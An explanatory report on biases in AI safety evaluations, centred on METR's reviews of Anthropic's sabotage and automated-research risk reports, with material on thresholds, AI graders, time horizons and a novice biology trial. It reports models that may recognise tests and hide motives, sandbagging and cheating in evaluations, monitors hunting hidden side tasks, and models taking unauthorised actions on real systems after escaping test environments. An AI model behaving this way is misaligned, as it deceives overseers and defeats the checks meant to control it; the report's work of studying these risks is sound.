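| Sabotage risk is very low | Agree | Agree |
| Each specific route to catastrophe adds little risk | Agree on all nine | Agree on five of eight, mostly agree on three |
| The model cannot hide what Anthropic needs to detect | Mostly agree | Uncertain |
| The model's abilities at complex tasks are limited | Agree | Agree, with significant issues in the reasoning |

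METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in 2025 was about reasoning that a model does not write down. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a bad motive, might be simple enough to need no written reasoning.

By 2026 the disagreement had grown. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reached weaker verdicts on three routes because they all depended on the same doubtful alignment assessment, in which Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals. METR thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise that many of the scenarios were artificial. It also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more.

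METR also found little evidence that put an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR recommended developing more rigorous tests.

Learning of an error in one experiment can make evaluators trust the others less. Anthropic told METR privately that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's skill at it. METR became slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments.

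METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals, but it still agreed that the overall risk was very low because it thought the model's other limits would make ambitious sabotage difficult. It also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is some evidence against frequent or clumsy sabotage, but not against sabotage by a model that waits for a better opportunity. Developers also don't have such a record when deciding whether to release a model for the first time.

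The reviews improved the argument. Between drafts of the first review, significant issues fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine, partly because Anthropic had addressed METR's objections. But METR defines a critical issue as a single severe one, so several significant issues with a common cause could undermine a conclusion without any counting as critical.

### Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out

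A developer can also treat a capability threshold as reached without settling whether the model has the capability. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" safeguards, a stricter set of security measures and filters. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. Later in 2025, OpenAI treated a release as High capability in biology and chemistry for the first time, with ChatGPT agent, and then did the same with GPT-5. It applied the same reasoning to Astra's cyber ability in August 2026.

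The evidence on GPT-5 was ambiguous. On a set of questions about hands-on biological knowledge, the models OpenAI tested all beat a strong individual expert score of 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. SecureBio found the helpful-only version of GPT-5 broadly similar in ability to the helpful-only version of o3, a model OpenAI had released before it treated any model as High. Since the measured difference between the models was small, either the earlier decision about o3 was too lenient or OpenAI had become more cautious.

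Whether precaution is worthwhile depends on more than the possibility of harm. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, *H* the expected harm if it does and the developer adds no safeguards, *s* the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost. The safeguards are worth having if *p* × *s* × *H* > *C*, or:

*p* > *C* / (*s* × *H*)

In an invented example, safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent 80% of an expected harm (*H*) of 50 units. They are worth their cost if the probability that the model has the capability is above 2.5%. At 1% they cost more than they save, even though nobody has ruled the capability out. For a weapon that could cause a pandemic, *H* may be so large that even a very small probability justifies safeguards.

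Safeguards also restrict legitimate users. OpenAI trained GPT-5 never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use biology, and it says its high-risk category can include work on vaccines and medicines. With safeguards on, the model refused every prompt in SecureBio's agent and long-form tests. A vaccine researcher loses detailed help whether or not the model could have enabled a novice to build a weapon.

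The case for precaution seems strong for the biological designations of 2025, because a pandemic, unlike an overly strict filter, cannot be reversed. It is weaker for harms that are smaller or easier to reverse. Precaution also requires a developer to show that its safeguards work. OpenAI no longer had to show that GPT-5 lacked the capability, but it had to show that users could not cause severe harm with the safeguards in place.

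### When the evidence supports no conclusion

Some test results are about equally likely whether or not the model has the dangerous capability. By Bayes' rule, such a result should leave the evaluator's estimate about the same. An evaluator who put the chance of the capability at 20% before the test should still put it at about 20% afterwards.

Reporting "We found no evidence of the capability" would then be misleading, because readers may assume that the test could have found some. In a hypothetical test of hacking skill, an evaluator could instead write: "The model appeared to recognise our tests, and we could not tell whether it held back. Our results do not show whether it is above or below the threshold. We would need to fine-tune the model to find out." If the result depends on a choice in the analysis, as it did with how to treat cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator can publish the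 result under each option.

The developer still has to decide whether to release the model. Barnett and Thiergart would have it stop, while under a precautionary policy it would add safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold. If the developer hasn't committed to either response beforehand, it can release the model as though the evaluator had cleared it.

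## How do evaluators' expectations and choices bias their judgement?

Evaluators decide which questions to ask, whose answers to check and when to stop looking. If they expect a particular result, each of these decisions can make that result more likely, even when everyone involved is honest. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 contains an unusually well-documented case, because METR read the staff survey behind one of the report's conclusions and published its objections in May.

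Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to separate safe from dangerous levels of ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding.

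### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so the result would have been identical if all of them had believed the chance was 40%, which is far from "very low". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

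The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read in the title and first line that the survey would help rule in or out "ASL-4", Anthropic's next level of safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought it was reasonable to mention the purpose, but it also thought the framing could have nudged people towards understating the model's ability. It rated this a minor issue, and nobody has measured the effect.

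Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than the lowest, most reassuring one. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they meant, but did not message the others. It said the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of them then put the chance below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no.

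In its original review, METR called the miscount a significant issue. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, and one had not directly answered. METR dropped the objection from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the miscount.

METR found no reason to think that the follow-up messages had strongly pressured anyone, although it saw only summaries of them. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because the question combined a job level, a deadline and an assumption about tools. But if several people misread the question in a way that made the model look more capable, some of the other 11 may have misread it in a way that made the model look less capable.

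### Checking only the worrying answers

Questioning only the people who gave worrying answers can make the final count too low, as an invented example shows. Suppose 6 of 16 people truly believe a model could replace a researcher, and a quarter of all answers are mistaken. On average, 4.5 of the six give the worrying answer (6 × 0.75), as do 2.5 of the other ten (10 × 0.25), for a total of 7. The evaluators question everyone who gave a worrying answer and correct the 2.5 mistaken ones, which leaves 4.5. They never question the 1.5 people who gave a reassuring answer by mistake. Checking everyone would have given the true figure, 6.

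For *T* people who truly hold the worrying view and an error rate *e*, one-sided checking leaves the count too low by *T* × *e*. A larger survey doesn't help, because with 1,600 people in the same proportions the count would be 450 instead of 600. The table shows how the result depends on how many of the 16 hold the view:

| People who truly hold the worrying view | Expected worrying answers at first | After checking only those | After checking everyone |
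|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 12 | 10 | 9 | 12 |

If only one person holds the view, one-sided checking brings the count much closer to the truth. If errors are equally common in both directions, one-sided checking is worse than no checking once more than a third of the people hold the view.

Following up only on worrying answers probably did limited damage by itself in Anthropic's survey. If the follow-ups were accurate, the survey could have missed only those worried employees who first gave a reassuring answer by mistake. At an error rate of 25%, the chance that two worried people would both make that mistake is about 6%, and for six people it is about 0.02%. These figures assume that the mistakes were independent, but the survey's framing could have pushed everyone in the same direction. The argument also assumes that nobody abandoned a sincere answer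 when a colleague questioned it. The coarse answer scale was probably a more serious fault than the follow-up, and METR likewise rated the scale a significant problem and the follow-up a minor one.

One-sided checking can also make a model look more capable, as when METR looked for faulty tasks only in the failed runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### A right conclusion from inadequate evidence

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original report alone. Anthropic privately shared further material, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how employees used it. METR found this helpful but still insufficient, so it also relied on its own test results and on the model's months of public use without credible reports that it had automated a field of research.

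The survey would have given the same reassuring result for a more capable model if employees had put the chance of replacement just under 50%. A correct result for Opus 4.6 is therefore little reason to trust the method for its successors.

METR's ratings of the flaws in Anthropic's argument depended partly on what it already believed. It rated none of them "critical", meaning severe enough to change its verdict. METR says that without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and, if the answers had not satisfied it, rated some of the same flaws critical. Because the ratings also reflect METR's confidence in the conclusion, the objections themselves are a better guide to how good Anthropic's argument was.

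### How well do people judge AI's effect on their own work?

METR also doubted the survey because of an experiment it had run in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, who chose 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, gives the predictions and the result. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they amount to:

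| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

Experts in economics and machine learning did even worse, predicting 61 and 62 minutes. As Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) points out, the developers couldn't be blinded to whether they were using AI. But they had estimated each task's length before they knew whether AI would be allowed. METR examined 20 features of the experiment that could have caused the slowdown and concluded that its design was unlikely to be the main reason.

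The developers overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's employees made the same kind of error, they would have overestimated Opus 4.6, which would make their reassuring answers more convincing. METR doubted more broadly that people can give well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work, and especially that they can judge the most a model could do when they have spent little time with it. They could easily underestimate the model as a result.

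The measured slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. The *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) presents METR's newer data on how AI speeds up developers. But the old result now shapes expectations too. On *wunan's Shortform*, a commenter cites the trial as a reason to disbelieve Anthropic's heaviest AI users, who had reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of over three. The trial is a good reason to distrust self-reports, but it cannot show how much newer tools help.

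### What changed by August 2026

In its second risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research. The podcaster Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors) that the new threshold is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. This changed the question from whether a model could replace an employee to how fast the company was improving its models. Anthropic still rated the risk low, but according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it did so with less conviction because its best task-based tests had become saturated.

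Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with the estimate, but it made Anthropic look further from its threshold than its own figures did.

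METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and adds that these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 people, rather than relying mainly on documents from Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from the published report. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

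Staff opinion was still part of the evidence. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what employees had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, because people had put little effort into their answers and faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor. Even accurate answers could be compatible with METR's estimate. If AI made 55% of a project's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the project as a whole would go only about twice as fast:

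1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, their expectations are unlikely to have produced the finding. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Preconceptions can more easily bias judgements about the acceleration's cause than about its size. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

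### Which models and dates to include

METR's estimate of the acceleration comes largely from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The result depends on which models the analysts include. The figures below come from METR's assessment, as reported by Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and from an earlier Anthropic system card:

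| Analysis | Rate of progress relative to before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier calculation, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's alternative choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

Anthropic's threshold of two lies inside this range, so an analyst could defend a verdict on either side. METR offers two possible reasons why the figure is lower with all developers' models: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The baseline also matters, because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look exceptional.

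The choice of measure can also affect how large an improvement looks. Model 2, an internal Anthropic model, scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on an index called AECI, a gap that *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Evaluators could cite whichever result matched the size of improvement they expected.

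Similar choices affect time horizons. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to its test suite and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the update that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. METR's own figures, published in *Time Horizon 1.1*, show how much depends on where the trend line starts:

| Trend measured from | Doubling time | Growth over six months |
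|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 1.9 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 times |

An evaluator calculating a six-month safety margin would need one more than twice as large with the last trend as with the first. Starting the trend early can hide a recent change of pace, while starting it late captures the change but relies on fewer models, so each model affects the result more.

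### METR's correction of its time-horizon model

METR estimates a time horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In a standard version, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has failed few tasks near or above its horizon, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

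For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If the curve passed through the same 80% point but were 10% steeper, the 50% horizon would be 3 hours 53 minutes, or 19% shorter. The model's results on short tasks would look almost the same.

METR made a correction of about this size in March 2026. It had put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, which Natural 20's *The Scariest Chart in AI* presented as a break in the curve. The estimate fell to about 12 hours after METR corrected its statistical model, as *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* explains. The correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. That is small compared with the uncertainty in most of these estimates, but running the same tasks more often would not have revealed the problem.

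Evaluators also choose how to interpret uncertainty. The upper limit of the estimate for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR considered this likely to be noise from limited test data. METR may well be right about the most likely value, but limited data are a reason to consider the high upper limit when making a safety decision, since the model could be much more capable than the best estimate.

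### When to stop and which runs to count

An evaluator who sees a surprising result will usually look for a mistake, while an expected result may get no second look. This turns expectations into an unwritten *stopping rule*, a rule for when to end the testing. Suppose a test correctly gives an alarm for 80% of models with a dangerous capability and wrongly gives one for 20% of models without it. Evaluators can run it up to three times, and each run is independent:

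| Stopping rule | Alarm reported when the model has the capability | Alarm reported when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Run once | 80% | 20% |
| Repeat after an alarm, stop at the first clean result | 51% | 1% |
| Repeat after a clean result, stop at the first alarm | 99% | 49% |

Evaluators who doubt every alarm would miss almost half of the dangerous models, while those who doubt every clean result would wrongly flag almost half of the harmless ones. Either rule can be reasonable, depending on how harmful each error would be, but readers can interpret the result only if they know which rule the evaluators followed. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that the point at which evaluators stop investigating can also matter. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would block further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of them had changed several times as more information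 arrived, and it was not confident in its final view.

Evaluators have similar freedom when they choose which runs to exclude. An evaluator who decided how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating only after seeing the resulting time horizons could have supported almost any conclusion. METR avoided this by publishing all three estimates and identifying its standard method.

### AI models as graders

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge AI work, partly because there is too much of it for people to read. Anthropic used its own models to rate its research tasks on its R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI working fully autonomously). At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. The share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude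 now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

A grader that favoured Claude's work would inflate the index, but the February figure limits how much of the rise this could explain. The AL4 share in February was below 1%, so the grader could not have wrongly assigned more than about 1% of lower-level tasks to AL4. The same error rate would add at most about one point in August. The rate may have changed, though. As Claude took on more of the work, more tasks probably fell close to the line between AL3 and AL4, where a grader is most likely to make mistakes. A newer grader model might also draw that line elsewhere.

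AI graders can find real problems. The one METR used to check GPT-5's reasoning for sandbagging also detected many cases of cheating. But AI graders vary in accuracy. In METR's experiments with AI monitors that looked for agents pursuing a hidden second task, detection depended on how capable the monitor was relative to the agent.

Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6 and had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade them for signs of refusal or sandbagging. A researcher then reviewed the transcripts that Sonnet had flagged, according to the passage of the system card quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*. This review could correct Sonnet's false alarms but not find the cases it had missed. To estimate how many it had missed, the researcher would also have had to read a random sample of the transcripts that Sonnet had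 passed.

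## How do the assumptions of the time shape what is tested and concluded?

Evaluators of any period share beliefs about what AI can do and how it could cause harm, and build their tests around them. A shared belief is harder to notice than one person's expectation, because people rarely argue about what they all accept. For example, evaluators long assumed that a model would try its best on a test. Other shared beliefs have proved wrong since 2019, and some had made AI look more dangerous than it was.

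### Danger before public release

Many early safety policies were written on the assumption that the danger began when a developer released a model to the public, so evaluators concentrated on tests just before release. This was reasonable while the main worry was a malicious customer. Manufacturers in other industries also test before sale, crash-testing cars and checking toys for choking hazards, because those products mainly endanger the people who use them.

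METR challenged this assumption in January 2025. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and employees can misuse it. A model acting on its own could sabotage research or copy its weights to outside computers during training. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this. METR still considered such tests necessary, but it wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, to forecast the abilities of future models, and to disclose how they manage the risks of unreleased models.

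Anthropic had no plan to release its Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A policy that covered only released models would never have required anyone to assess it. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 covers an internal model if the company itself decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, through misalignment or automated research. Anthropic must then publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision.

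Anthropic also reviewed Model 2 before using it widely, and began with a limited internal deployment. thezvi reports that this early review was much shorter than a full one, and that such reviews rely mostly or entirely on evidence from earlier versions of the model.

Evaluators also assumed that a model under test could not reach anything outside the exercise. They often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full hacking ability, which seems harmless if that assumption holds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how several models under test took unauthorised actions on real computer systems in 2026, in some cases because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic now mostly assumes that a model can escape its test environment, according to thezvi.

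### From self-copying to faster research

Anthropic has repeatedly changed its thresholds for AI that acts on its own. The changelog and current text of its policy give these stages:

| Date | What Anthropic treated as the warning sign |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | The ability to copy itself and survive on its own, which would trigger stricter safeguards |
| October 2024 | The same ability, which would now trigger only further evaluation, and a new threshold for models that significantly advance AI development |
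| March 2025 | Full automation of entry-level AI research, and, as a separate level, a dramatic acceleration of progress |
| July 2026 | Replacement of all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or a doubled pace of progress that plausibly results from automation |

Anthropic's 2023 threshold for self-copying erred on the side of caution. Anthropic explains that it wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It later concluded that self-copying at the level it first considered did not require the stricter safeguards.

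By 2026 Anthropic's attention had moved to the automation of AI research. In its February risk report, the company considered the risk low because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research. Full automation was a reasonable line to choose because it is easier to define than a partial speed-up. METR objected that AI could still greatly accelerate progress if it did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. METR was therefore uncertain whether the absence of full automation was enough to make the risk low.

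A simple calculation supports METR's objection. If choosing a project's direction takes 10% of its time and AI makes everything else almost instant, the project goes up to ten times as fast, even though people still do part of the work. The real gain would be smaller because experiments would still need computing time.

The current threshold counts acceleration as well as full automation. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, giving ninefold growth overall. At double the pace, growth would be 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

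Anthropic calls a doubled pace a potential early warning. In a passage of its August risk report quoted by thezvi, it says the scenario most relevant to its decisions is growth of between 1,000 and 10 billion times within a year. On the figures in Anthropic's illustration, 1,000-fold growth needs only about 3.1 times the normal pace (ln 1,000 / ln 9), so the early warning could come shortly before the danger.

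The threshold also leaves out acceleration that only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have slowed by half without AI, but AI keeps it steady, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. Anthropic reasons that the steady trend would probably continue. But if whatever was slowing progress went away, the hidden acceleration would appear all at once. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

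A developer may revise a threshold because it has learned something, or because a model is about to cross that threshold. thezvi expects developers to change their thresholds when a crossing looks harmless, and argues that they should need much stronger reasons to loosen a rule while a decision is pending. A dated changelog helps readers judge why a threshold changed by letting them compare each revision with the test results of the time.

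### Tests that ran out of hard tasks

Evaluators used to assume, when they built tests, that models would be unable to do the hardest tasks for a long time. When models failed most tasks that take a person an hour, evaluators had little reason to spend months writing tasks that take a person a week. Every model would have scored zero, so evaluators would have learned nothing about how they differed.

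Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a skilled person 16 hours or more. If a model solved three of those five, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks would run from 15% to 95%. A model that solved all five might have a time horizon of 20 hours or 200 hours.

Evaluators can estimate in advance when a test will run out. If the best time horizon is *h*, the longest tasks take *L* hours and horizons double every *d* months, the test has this many months left:

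*d* × log₂(*L*/*h*)

If AI models have a time horizon of one hour and a test's longest tasks take 16 hours, the horizon must double four times to reach them. That takes 28 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, but 16 months if it doubles every four. The test's developers may need much of that time to build its successor.

By February 2026 most of Anthropic's own tests of autonomous work had reached this point, so the company turned to a staff survey. METR later added longer and more open-ended tasks. Anthropic also built CoBench, the test on which Model 2 scored 62.8%. In CoBench, a model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%, according to thezvi.

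Removing the easy problems makes the test useful again, but it also lowers models' scores. Suppose half the original problems were removed because Mythos Preview could solve them. A model that solved all of those and 62.8% of the rest would score 81% on the full set. Readers who see only the 62.8% may underestimate how much of the staff's past work the model could have done.

### The dispute over hands-on skill

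In biology, evaluators still disagree about whether the old assumption was wrong. Many specialists believed, with good reason, that the need for hands-on skill would keep amateurs with a chatbot from making biological weapons. Trained scientists often struggle to repeat a technique from its written description alone, and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with money and educated members, failed to make effective biological weapons in the 1990s.

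In a 2025 paper for RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that developers' safety assessments relied too heavily on the assumption that practical laboratory knowledge is hard to write down. They reported that models from 2024 could already guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Results from the Virology Capabilities Test, also from 2025, cast further doubt on the assumption, because models outscored experts on the kind of practical troubleshooting that was supposed to be hard to put into words. Both studies examined what models can write, and neither had a novice carry out the advice in a laboratory.

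In the Active Site trial, novices tried to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Those with language models completed this core sequence no more often than those with only the internet (5.2% against 6.6%). Hong and colleagues report that participants had 39 four-hour sessions and unlimited attempts, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

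The cell-growing result counts against the belief that hands-on skill is a strong barrier. Participants had to keep human kidney cells alive through three transfers to fresh containers, with at least 85% of the cells living in the last two. Specialists had expected this to be hard without a teacher because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the participants with only the internet succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, so videos may have taught some of the skills that specialists thought only a mentor could teach.

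Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than the researchers had expected. Part of the difficulty with DNA was intellectual, such as choosing the right fragments. The trial therefore suggests that "hands-on skill" covers several barriers that differ greatly in difficulty. An evaluator who relies on hands-on skill as a barrier has to specify which step would stop a novice, and why a better model or a good video would not help.

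Models may also have helped more than the main result suggests. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with language models succeeded than of the group without them. The group with models also grew cells about six days earlier. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models grew the cells, compared with 62.5% of those without.

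When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that language models would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to measure, but it is more consistent with a modest benefit than with no benefit.

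The old belief that expertise is the main barrier persists in current policy. Since May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons has depended on whether a model could stand in for scarce specialists, whose expertise Anthropic describes as "currently the primary barrier". thezvi accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

The company's estimate of the risk from such weapons also depends on who could attempt an attack. According to thezvi, Anthropic puts the chance that a given actor makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance of success at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. The product is a risk per actor of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. Anthropic's overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade is ten times higher, which is consistent with about ten actors.

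If AI lowered the barrier enough for 100 groups to try instead of ten, the top of the range would rise from 2% to about 18% per decade. thezvi objects that the chance of success also depends on how much help AI provides.

### What the trial shows about later models

A trial of mid-2025 models can't set an upper limit on how much later models could help a novice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case, since models, user interfaces and people's skill with them all improve. The trial also covered that summer's models unevenly, as participants got GPT-5 only on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 only on day 35.

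The results from the internet-only group should stay useful for longer because they show how far novices get without language models. Later studies can use them as a rough baseline. Evaluators who claim that later models have closed the gap between on-screen and laboratory results need their own evidence.

Repeating the trial for each generation of models would be expensive. If 6.6% of novices succeed without help, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group, instead of about 76, for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Testing single steps, such as choosing DNA fragments, would be cheaper and would address the specific mistakes earlier models made.

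### When developers were too alarmed

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the largest version because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. GPT-2 wrote much better than earlier models, nobody knew how well others could detect its output, and OpenAI could not have taken the weights back once they were published. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

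Concern shifted from fluent text to specific severe harms, which is why today's thresholds cover weapons, hacking and AI research. People later used stronger models to write spam and propaganda, so nine months without visible misuse of GPT-2 does not show that the original fear was unfounded. OpenAI was too worried about GPT-2 itself, but delaying its release did little harm and allowed time to study it.

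### Do experts err in one direction?

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, has some of the best records on this question. In 2022 it asked AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, about AI progress. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), it compared their forecasts with the results. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened:

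| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four. The institute found the same tendency in biology. Most of the specialists it surveyed around the start of 2025 did not expect a model to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 appears to have done so in April 2025.

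In the laboratory, experts and superforecasters erred in the other direction. They forecast that 27% of novices with language models and 12% of those without would succeed. Four of the 77 novices with language models succeeded, as did five of the 76 without. If the true rate for the first group had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. The forecast for the second group was less clearly wrong, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

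The trial is less informative about the forecast that models would help. The experts expected models to make success 2.25 times as likely (27/12), which is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. They may therefore have been right about the size of the benefit, even though they clearly misjudged how hard the tasks were.

Experts therefore underestimated how well models would do on benchmarks and overestimated how often novices would succeed in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. These few records give evaluators no basis for adjusting every expert forecast in the same direction. Raising all forecasts to correct for the underestimated benchmark scores would have made the laboratory forecast less accurate.

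### Hindsight

A forecast can be wrong without being biased. Events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, and when one does, the forecast looks foolish even if it was reasonable. To find bias, evaluators need many forecasts and must know how closely the outcomes depend on each other.

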